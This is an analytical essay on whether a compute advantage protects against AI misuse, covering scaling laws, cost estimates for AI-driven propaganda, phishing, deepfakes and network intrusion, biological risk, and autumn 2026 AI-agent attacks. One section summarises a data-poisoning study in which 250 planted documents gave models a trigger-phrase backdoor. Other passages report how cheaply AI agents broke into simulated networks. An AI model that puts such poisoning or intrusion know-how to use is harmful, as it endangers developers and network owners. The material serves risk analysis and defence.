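If a developer has 10,000 times less training compute than the leader and equally good methods, its model will probably fail 4 to 16 times as often on a single step of a task. This could be a minor or a crippling handicap, so we can't translate a compute gap into a gap in ability without knowing what the attacker is trying to do. For example, a model that gets 92% of steps right looks almost as good as one that gets 98% right, but it will hardly ever complete 50 steps in a row without a mistake.

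### From compute to errors

Error falls with training compute according to a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same fraction. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the formula

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is training compute in FLOP, L is the loss and 1.7 is the floor that no amount of compute can remove. More compute shrinks only the part above the floor, and to halve that part a developer needs 2^(1/0.155) times as much compute, or about 90 times.

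An attacker cares about completing tasks, which loss doesn't measure directly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) connects loss to task success with a short argument. If E is the part of the loss above the floor, the model produces the right token with a probability of about e^(−E) and gets a whole answer of T tokens right with a probability of about e^(−ET). When errors are rare, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly E × T, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute, the same as halving E. The argument assumes that tokens are independent and that a single wrong one ruins the answer, so the result is only a rough baseline.

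Suppose the leader's model fails on 2% of steps. A follower with 10,000 times less effective compute has a model with an error rate 10,000^0.155 ≈ 4.2 times as high, so it fails on 8.3% of steps. If a task consists of n independent steps and any failure ruins it, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^n.

| Follower's effective compute | Failures per step | Success on one step | Success on 50 steps | Steps at even odds |
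|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 2% | 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 10 times less | 2.9% | 97% | 23% | 24 |
| 500 times less | 5.2% | 95% | 7% | 13 |
| 10,000 times less | 8.3% | 92% | 1.3% | 8 |
| 1 million times less | 17% | 83% | 0.01% | 4 |

The 500-fold gap is between Grok 4 and what the criminal group with 42 chips could train in a year. The last column shows the length of task that the model completes half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for this length, ln(0.5)/ln(p).

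When two models differ in compute by a factor of 10,000, the leader's success rate on a single step is six percentage points higher. The same leader is 28 times as likely to succeed on 50 steps, and it can manage tasks about four times as long.

A follower can partly make up for its lower chance of success by trying repeatedly. With a 1.3% chance per attempt, it needs about 78 attempts on average, while the leader needs about three. Running a model 28 times as often is usually far cheaper than training one with 10,000 times the compute. The gap may therefore matter little to an attacker who loses nothing by failing and can tell when an attempt has worked. It matters more when failure prevents further attempts, as when a burglar sets off an alarm on the first try.

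Retries also help less when some problems are too hard for the model. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured pass rates on coding tests with repeated attempts and found that the shortfall from a perfect score fell only as a power of the number of attempts. If the model had the same independent chance of success on each attempt at every problem, the shortfall would eventually fall exponentially, which is much faster.

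### How well the example fits real models

Krajewski and colleagues also tested whether accuracy follows a power law in training compute. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights in 130 experiments and scored them on twelve common tests. They found that −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α differ from test to test. When Q is close to 1, −log Q is almost the same as the error rate, so this is the same kind of law as in the example. A formula fitted to their smaller runs predicted accuracy in runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about two percentage points.

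The law held only above a minimum amount of compute for each task, and only if the training data covered the subject. Models trained on general web text alone did no better than chance on code and mathematics. An attacker who lacks the right data can't count on compute to make up for it.

Data on commercial and academic models suggests that compute matters more than the 90-fold rule implies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so four orders of magnitude would multiply them by 24. If the leader gets 98% right, its odds are 49 to 1, and the follower's are only about 2 to 1. The follower would then fail on 32% of steps instead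 of 8.3%. It would complete 50 steps about three times in a billion attempts, so an attacker could not afford enough retries to make up for the gap.

We should be careful with this larger figure, because it comes from test questions rather than the steps of a task, and because models of that period scored well below 98%. The data also shows that compute only loosely determines ability. After allowing for developer, compute and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A follower who trains an unusually efficient model could offset more than one of the four orders of magnitude. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, so efficiency alone is unlikely to produce the world's best model.

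METR, an organization that tests AI models, provides a longer record. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that the time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about 1,200-fold over six years. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the compute used to train leading models grew at least 10,000-fold over roughly the same period.

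Better methods increased effective compute further, by 3.5 times a year on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate or by 10 times a year at the central rate for catching up. If growth in effective compute explains all the growth in task length, a leader with a 10,000-fold advantage can do tasks 17 to 50 times as long as the follower can. The MMLU-Pro figures give a factor of about 19, so 20 or so is a better guess for long tasks than the factor of about four in the table above. However, some of the historical growth came from models reasoning for longer, and this calculation wrongly attributes that part to training.

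Whitfill and colleagues also compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share methods but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute in a roughly straight line for about four orders of magnitude, although it leveled off somewhat at the top. They consider this consistent with a power law but not decisive, since they had only two families to compare.

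The assumption that steps are independent also fails for real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion weights, made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors, and larger models were no more resistant.

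Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. When a single turn contained many steps, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four steps, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. Reasoning training and extra inference therefore increased the length of task the model could complete in one turn at least 25-fold, without a larger pretraining run. An attacker can get the same benefit by downloading a reasoning model.

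### Why abilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better chips and methods. The access effect is that a given ability gets cheaper, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys more ability. Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better program than in 2017, and so could companies spending millions.

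Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the investor reaches X first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the investor has moved far beyond X. The individual may now be dangerous, despite still being behind the other two.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between an ability's first discovery and its spread the critical period, because society has that long to prepare. For an attacker who has to train the model, this period is the same as the wait calculated earlier, which is 3.4 years if the leader spends 10,000 times as much as the attacker and costs fall 14.9-fold a year.

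The critical period gets longer if leaders increase their budgets and the attacker doesn't. Training costs at the frontier have risen by a factor of about 3.5 a year, so the ratio between the cost of the newest abilities and the attacker's budget starts out 3.5 times larger each year. That adds log(3.5)/log(14.9) years, or between five and six months, to the attacker's wait. The attacker still gets each year's best ability, but the delay after it first appears grows from 3.4 years for this year's to 3.9 years for next year's.

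The period often lasts only months, because it ends as soon as someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Defenders can also lose time at the start, because a developer may not notice what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available, in which case the attacker may learn of them as early as anyone else.

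They also describe conditions that change the value of a lead. When a small increase in compute produces a new ability, as has happened with three-digit addition, only the leader has it for a while. When performance approaches a ceiling, the others catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one is now worth little. But where the reward goes to whoever is best, as in high-speed trading, a tiny lead can be worth nearly all of that reward.

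### How diminishing returns can close the gap

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a developer on a small fixed budget will eventually almost match the leader, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially. They call models trained on such a budget "meek". In their calculation, two developers start level, with $1,000 of training compute each. One keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the other spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by 2.8, and both developers benefit. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader. After t years, the difference in loss is

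1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)],

where C₀ is the compute they both started with. The difference is zero at the start. It grows as the leader pulls ahead, and then shrinks because both terms are approaching zero. If a and b are the yearly growth factors of the two developers, here 3.9 and 14, the peak comes after

t = ln(ln b / ln a) / (0.155 × ln(b/a)) years,

which works out to 3.3 years. The gap closes much more slowly than it opened, and takes until about the ninth year to fall to half its peak.

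The timing depends on rates that nobody knows well. If methods improve 10-fold a year, chips improve 1.49-fold and the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold, the peak comes after two years. If methods improve at the public, small-scale rate of 1.57-fold a year, the peak comes after almost five years. Gundlach and colleagues also tried an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, which moved the peak to about ten years. Methods that help large training runs more than small ones would also delay the peak.

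Someone who only wants to run models catches up much sooner than someone who wants to train them. When the cost of running a model falls tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so the larger model typically took 100 times as much compute to train, which someone else paid for.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had rapidly approached the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they looked at models of a constant size, to approximate a fixed training budget, the gap with the best models seemed steady or growing. They call these data inconclusive. Their argument also assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn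 by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since such models can keep acquiring skills that no human text contains.

The ratio between two models' losses above the floor can grow even as the difference in loss shrinks. After ten years, the leader in the paper's example has about 340,000 times the meek developer's compute. The difference in loss is well past its peak, but the meek model's loss above the floor is still seven times the leader's, and that ratio rises every year. If an attacker's success depends on the ratio, the meek developer never catches up.

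### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues, who include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, work out which measures of performance show the gap closing. They consider any measure P(C) that changes smoothly with effective training compute C and never gets worse as compute increases. The leader's compute grows by a factor of b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, which is still greater than 1. They call the measure meek if

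P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every choice of a, b and starting compute C₀. If the gap doesn't vanish, the measure is mighty.

Every measure with an upper limit is meek. Suppose no model can score above some ceiling on a test, however much compute its developer uses. As the leader's and follower's compute both grow without limit, their scores rise toward that same ceiling. The leader gets close first and then has almost nothing left to gain, so the gap between their scores shrinks.

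If a measure P(C) has no upper limit, whether it is meek depends on how fast it grows. Provided that its growth eventually settles into a regular pattern, it is meek if and only if P(C)/log log C approaches zero. The double logarithm comes from how the developers' compute grows. After t years, the logarithm of the leader's compute is t × log b + log C₀, and the logarithm of the follower's is t × log a + log C₀. As t grows, the ratio of these logarithms approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, so on the measure log log C the leader's advantage approaches a constant above zero. The gap closes only on measures that grow more slowly than log log C.

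Hardly any unbounded measure in common use grows as slowly as the double logarithm, which rises by the same amount between 10^13 and 10^26 FLOP as between 10^26 and 10^52 FLOP. Time horizons and playing strength in games have risen as powers of compute, which is far faster, so both are mighty. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the set of meek measures is the same if each developer's compute grows only as a power of time rather than exponentially.

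People can often describe one ability with either kind of measure.

| Meek: the gap closes | Mighty: the gap remains |
|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | Number of times the error rate has fallen tenfold |
| Success rate on four-hour tasks | Length of task completed half the time |
| Win rate against a given chess player | Playing strength with no upper limit |

In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A supercomputer would beat the phone, but its win rate against people would be hardly any higher. Similarly, how much a compute gap matters to an attacker depends on whether the attacker has to outdo an unaided human or a defender's best AI.

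Fogelson and colleagues treat such contests as a separate, positional case, in which only the ranking counts. Their theorems don't cover this case because the result depends on the compute of several competitors at once. A government contract that always goes to the best model is an extreme example. Even if two models were so close to the same ceiling that nobody could tell them apart in ordinary use, the one with slightly more compute would win every time. If luck plays a part, the weaker model sometimes wins, and its win rate is the more useful measure.

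They apply the same distinction to misuse. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon is a fixed task, so a follower who becomes good enough at it gains little from further improvement. The leader's extra compute therefore gives it a head start but no lasting monopoly, which weakens the access claim for threshold harms. The number of targets an attacker can reach has no such limit, and the skill needed to adapt to active defenders depends on how good those defenders are. A compute gap can therefore support the volume and contest claims long after it stops supporting the access claim.

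### How long the gap can keep widening

The gap between a leader and a follower can grow for years even if it eventually shrinks. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizons. They start both at GPT-4's level and double the leader's horizon every seven months. The follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed because it benefits from better chips and methods but not from rising investment.

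With their figures, the leader's advantage on tasks that take a person four minutes peaks at about 10 percentage points after almost two years. On four-hour tasks, it peaks at about 47 points after nearly five years and falls back below 10 points only after about nine and a half years. By then the follower completes 90% of four-hour tasks. The tasks that the follower completes half the time would take a person about 50 hours, while those that the leader completes half the time would take more than 8,000 hours.

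Fogelson and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration rather than a forecast. A faster trend would shorten all the periods. The follower would also catch up sooner if the leaders' revenue grew too slowly to pay for ever more compute. Catching up would take longer if laboratories kept more of their methods secret, but the gap on a bounded measure would still close eventually as long as some progress continued to reach everyone.

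## How much compute do particular harms take?

Many harms that people fear from AI take very little compute. With about $6 of rented compute, an attacker could write all the posts for a propaganda campaign as large as one around Britain's 2016 Brexit referendum. In a British government test, a new OpenAI model typically needed $168 worth of use to break into a well-secured company network. These amounts don't depend on how much compute other people have, so we can't judge whether an attacker can afford them from the size of the largest data center.

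We can estimate the total from the cost of one attempt, c, the chance that it succeeds, p, and the number of successes the attacker needs, N. On average the attacker has to pay

N × c / p.

A threshold harm often requires only one success, such as stealing one database or releasing one pathogen. A shortage of inference compute then stops the attacker only if a single attempt takes a great deal of compute or is almost certain to fail. Harms that grow with each new victim can require millions of successes, so a shortage of compute is more likely to limit them.

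### Propaganda, fraud and fake images

Prateek Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, has made the most direct estimates of c and N for online campaigns. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), he based his examples on past campaigns so that their size would be realistic, and worked out what an AI system would have to generate to carry out each one.

| Campaign | Based on | Output | Time allowed |
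|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Twitter bots around the Brexit vote | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Targeted phishing | Fraud against the company Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails and two images | 15–30 days |
| Sexual deepfakes | The DeepNude app, 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Voice cloning | Telephone scams reported in 2023 | One spoken reply | 1–2 seconds |

During the Brexit campaign, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks. Ubiquiti, which makes network equipment, lost more than $46 million to criminals who posed as employees and asked colleagues to wire money. DeepNude turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, which extortionists have used to threaten victims.

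Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech. He ran open-weight models on a V100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2017, and measured how many operations and how much memory traffic each piece required. Longer posts and larger images required more. He added up the requirements for all the pieces in a campaign and divided by the time allowed to get the speed the attacker's hardware would have to sustain.

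Many of the inputs are uncertain, such as the length of a post or the size of the model an attacker would choose. Puri therefore repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, and kept the middle 95% of the results. He multiplied the upper estimates by ten because he had left out some work, such as looking up victims online or reasoning before each answer. He divided the lower estimates by ten because better software might let the models run on less compute.

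For all four campaigns, one V100, or the chip in an Apple desktop computer, could supply enough compute for much of the estimated range. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. By Nvidia's specifications, ten V100s have about as much capacity as 0.6 H100s. The largest data center has roughly 2.4 million times as much capacity as the ten V100s.

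A rough calculation shows why the Brexit campaign would need so little compute. Suppose the attacker wants 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each and gives the model a 150-token prompt for each post. That is 25 million tokens in total. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, so a model with 30 billion weights would need 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed would finish in about two hours, which gives the figure of $6.

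Voice cloning takes more compute because the system has to listen, compose an answer and speak it within a second or two. Puri's estimate covers one conversation at a time. A gang holding a thousand conversations at once would need many more chips, although one chip can often serve several callers. A shortage of compute therefore does limit the number of victims of live telephone fraud.

The simulation's main weakness is that it leaves out p. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for these campaigns, which he acknowledges nobody has fully proved. He cites an experiment in which a model with 7 billion weights was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and another in which people recognized fake faces only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But persuading one reader in an experiment is not the same as changing the result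 of a vote, and Puri's count of posts doesn't measure what the Brexit bots achieved. His phishing simulation also assumes that the criminals already control the company email accounts they write from, and gaining that control may well be the hardest part.

The evidence is better for sexual deepfakes. The original DeepNude was a small program that ran on ordinary hardware in 2019, and people downloaded it about 95,000 times in its first week. If small models are not capable enough for the other campaigns, an attacker can pay $66 an hour to rent the 24 chips that run Kimi K3. The Brexit posts would probably still cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

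Puri accepts that some harms grow with compute, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones. His figures allow a rough estimate for surveillance. A standard program uses about 80 billion FLOP to recognize the objects in one camera image. Checking one image a second from each of a million cameras would take 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or about 400 H100s at a tenth of their peak speed. That is almost ten times what the criminal group can rent with $1 million a year, but a tenth of what the small state can rent with $100 million. The volume claim therefore holds for the gang but not for the state, which is also much more likely to have a million cameras.

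### Breaking into computer networks

Extra compute raises the chance of success more clearly in hacking than in most other kinds of misuse. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests from early 2026 in which AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

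Success rises with the logarithm of the token budget, so an attacker's success rate falls less than proportionally when the budget is much smaller. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is 4.6 doublings above the smaller, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. An attacker with a tenth as many tokens for each attempt would have a success rate about 18 points lower.

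Short attempts can use fewer tokens per success than long ones. With the same example figures, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens with short attempts (2 million / 0.05) and 167 million with long ones (50 million / 0.30). This works only for tasks that a short attempt can sometimes complete. AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult tasks, the number of tokens used per success fell at first as they raised the budget, then rose because the extra tokens went into attempts that had already gone wrong.

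Longer jobs need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. The number of tokens rises as a power of the human time, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a job ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated network that AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3.

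Those 30 million tokens are a minimum, and models did better with more. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that on that network and a simulated industrial control system, increasing the tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the best models could reliably do jobs of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

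AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work. An attempt to exploit a software flaw gives immediate feedback, so a model can try something else if it fails. On a test of medical questions, which gives no such feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget.

The price of an attempt depends on the model as well as the number of tokens. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both always solved. An attacker who switched to the cheaper model could do about 45 times as many of these tasks for the same money. Switching doesn't help with harder work, because DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far into The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier.

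Some larger cost estimates are too high. One widely repeated figure put an attempt on The Last Ones by Anthropic's Mythos Preview at $12,500. According to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, this figure charges all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the price of text the model writes, while text the model reads costs $25 per million. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so most of its tokens are charged at the lower price, and the true cost was probably much closer to $2,500 or below it.

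The clearest result comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), which reports on three OpenAI models that tried to break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. AISI had planted weaknesses for models to find in its earlier networks but none in Zero Energy, and security experts reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on none.

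*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For $168, an attacker could rent an eight-chip server for less than eight hours. At $168 each, the criminal group with $1 million a year could pay for about 6,000 break-ins a year, so a shortage of compute would protect its victims only if the group wanted to attack many thousands of networks.

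A break-in at a real company could take much more compute. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team to respond to an attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network was smaller than most companies', which left fewer ways in but also less to search. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, and said GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or tokens.

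The best models still fail at some attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%, respectively. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Attackers also can't buy the version AISI tested, because the institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to paying customers. Without a way around those safeguards, an attacker has to use an open-weight model. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts was on The Last Ones, which is much easier than Zero Energy. At Claude Opus's price of $85 per attempt, that rate works out to $850 per success, which is still a small sum for a criminal. But the attacker lacks an unrestricted model good enough for a well-defended network, and more inference compute can only partly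 make up for that.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack is the clearest example of a threshold harm, because a pathogen that spreads needs only one release. AI could help an attacker in two ways that take very different amounts of compute. A general language model can give advice, and a specialized biological model can predict or design proteins and DNA.

Advice takes hardly any compute. Even at Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, an attacker could buy about 750,000 words, the length of several long books, for $125. Puri warns that someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might also need only minimal compute. The volume claim is irrelevant here, because if a model is able and willing to give dangerous advice, anyone who can use it can afford as much as they can read.

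Specialized models take more compute to train, though far less than leading language models. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as AlphaFold. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. Grok 4's training took roughly 230 times as much.

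At the 40% rate assumed earlier and the October 2026 rental price, training Evo 2 would cost about $2 million. The criminal group's 42 chips would take more than two years to train it, and the small state's 4,200 chips about eight days. Few attackers would have to train such a model, however, because the Arc Institute has published Evo 2's weights, and one or two H100s can run it. To keep the model from being useful for weapons, the developers relied on leaving viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, not on the price of compute.

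Neither kind of model can make a pathogen. As Puri points out, someone with a design still needs a laboratory to produce it. They also need materials, some of which suppliers control, and practical skills that biologists usually learn by working alongside others. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists, its own laboratories and a lot of money. It also tried for years to use biological weapons but is not known to have killed anyone with them.

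Laboratory work also limits how much an attacker could gain from more compute. A hacking agent can test thousands of ideas in an afternoon, while a biological design may take days or weeks to test, and a failed test may not show what went wrong. An attacker with a thousand times as much compute could produce many more designs but could not test any more of them. AISI found that extra compute helps less when feedback is slow or missing, which suggests the same limit, although AISI did not study laboratory work.

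These obstacles probably stop most would-be attackers, but they don't depend on how much compute a laboratory or government has. The controls on dangerous materials that Zuckerberg relies on would work equally well if everyone had the same number of chips. Researchers disagree about how far a patient and knowledgeable AI adviser can make up for missing skills. If it can largely replace them, the compute gap gives no protection, because giving the advice takes so little compute.

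### Poisoning a model's training data

In some attacks, the victim does most of the computing, so the attacker's share of total compute is a misleading measure. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker puts documents on the internet hoping that a developer will train a model on them. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

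The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a particular phrase. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250.

The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, and took about 470 times as much compute. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest models' training data and 0.00016% of the largest models'. If the attacker had needed to poison a constant percentage of the training data, they would have needed more than 5,000 documents for the largest models.

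An attacker can write 250 documents without any AI. The developer then supplies the compute that turns them into a hidden behavior, and training a larger model on more text doesn't dilute the attack. The result may not apply to every kind of poisoning. The behavior in the study, producing gibberish, is simple and fairly harmless, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. Developers also filter their data and train models further, which might remove the documents or their effect. And an attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect the documents.

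### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals have begun to use cheap AI agents against real networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had a language model operate hacking tools by itself, using programs that security professionals had built to test their clients' defenses. For the model, they used "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to a company's model.

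The NCSC saw Artex more often than any other program. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the agents in the British cases tried internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks knocked systems offline, and others gave the attackers access to a network that they could use later.

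The NCSC found that the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, and said that the agents' tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Typical openings were a forgotten password-like key or an unprotected connection between two programs. An agent can find these in minutes, even if people have overlooked them for years.

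These attacks needed only modest ability, so the attackers lost little by not having the best models. Two months earlier, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that flaws known for years were still "keeping attackers well fed", and that he had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. He argued that criminals want easy money and won't do difficult research unless they have to. For them, AI mainly lowers c and raises the N that one person can manage. Similarly, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts gains in speed, scale and efficiency rather than a change in what attackers want.

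These cases are good evidence against the access claim for ordinary hacking, because the attackers trained no models and didn't need large data centers. They are much weaker evidence about how much compute an attack takes, because the victim's logs show investigators what the agent did to the network but not how many tokens it used. If the attacker bought resold access, the chips belonged to an AI company that may not have known about the attack. Puri notes that public reports rarely even identify the model.

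The number of attacks is also hard to interpret. Agents are noisy, which the NCSC says makes them easy to detect, so its count may include most of the clumsy attacks and miss the careful ones. A rise could mean more attackers, more attempts by each attacker, or victims who have become better at recognizing AI. Three weeks before its announcement, the agency had sounded less certain. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing record numbers of newly discovered flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if attackers are using AI mostly on old weaknesses.

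Attackers may have done limited damage so far because they lacked compute, but they may also have used weak models, met good defenses, or stopped once they had something to sell. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to know how much compute attackers used in the attempts that failed, and most victims of a failed attempt never report it.

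## When does a defender's larger compute budget stop an attacker?

A defender's larger compute budget reliably stops an attacker who can win only by doing more computation than the defender, or more than anyone could ever do. Some security systems put attackers in that position, but few of the harms people fear from AI work this way. In software security, where the evidence is best, defenders with early access to a very strong model in 2026 found flaws much faster than they could fix them.

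### Contests that compute decides

The clearest case is guessing a 128-bit encryption key, which would take ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second. At the end of 2025, all the world's AI chips together could do about 4 × 10^22 operations a second. Even if they could test a key in one operation, which is a very generous assumption, the search would take about 270 million years.

The defender in this case doesn't need more compute than the attacker. A phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second and protect it from the largest data center, because each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the phone's. The message is safe because guessing the key would take so much work. A 56-bit key, long the American standard, would last less than a tenth of a second at the same rate of guessing.

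In Bitcoin, by contrast, the ratio of the defenders' computing power to the attacker's matters. Computers on the network compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block, to a shared record, and each computer's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the total computing power. To take back a payment, an attacker has to build a rival record without it and catch up with the one the honest computers are building.

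Suppose the attacker has a share q of the computing power and is one block behind. With probability q the attacker wins the next block and draws level. Otherwise the attacker falls two blocks behind and has to make up one block twice. If r is the chance of ever making up one block, then

r = q + (1 − q) × r².

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = q/(1 − q). The first applies when q is at least one half, so the attacker is certain to catch up eventually. The second applies when q is less than half. In that case, an attacker who is z blocks behind has to make up one block z times, so the chance of success is (q/(1 − q))^z.

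An attacker who has a tenth of the computing power and is six blocks behind has about a 2 in a million chance of catching up. The chance rises to 0.6% with 30% of the power and to 30% with 45%. An attacker with 10,000 times less power than the rest of the network has a chance of 10^−24. The odds are better for an attacker who starts building the rival record in secret as soon as the payment goes through. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, put that attacker's chance at about 2 in 10,000 with a tenth of the power.

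In both contests, nobody knows a shortcut that would replace the computing. In Bitcoin, every block that honest miners add also puts the attacker further behind, even if nobody has noticed the attack. Attackers mostly avoid such contests by stealing keys and passwords instead of guessing them. Bitcoin thieves, for example, usually take the owner's keys.

### When one success is enough

Most defenses stop only some attempts, so an attacker who needs one success can keep trying. Suppose a defense has a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. After 5,000 attempts, that chance is 99.3%.

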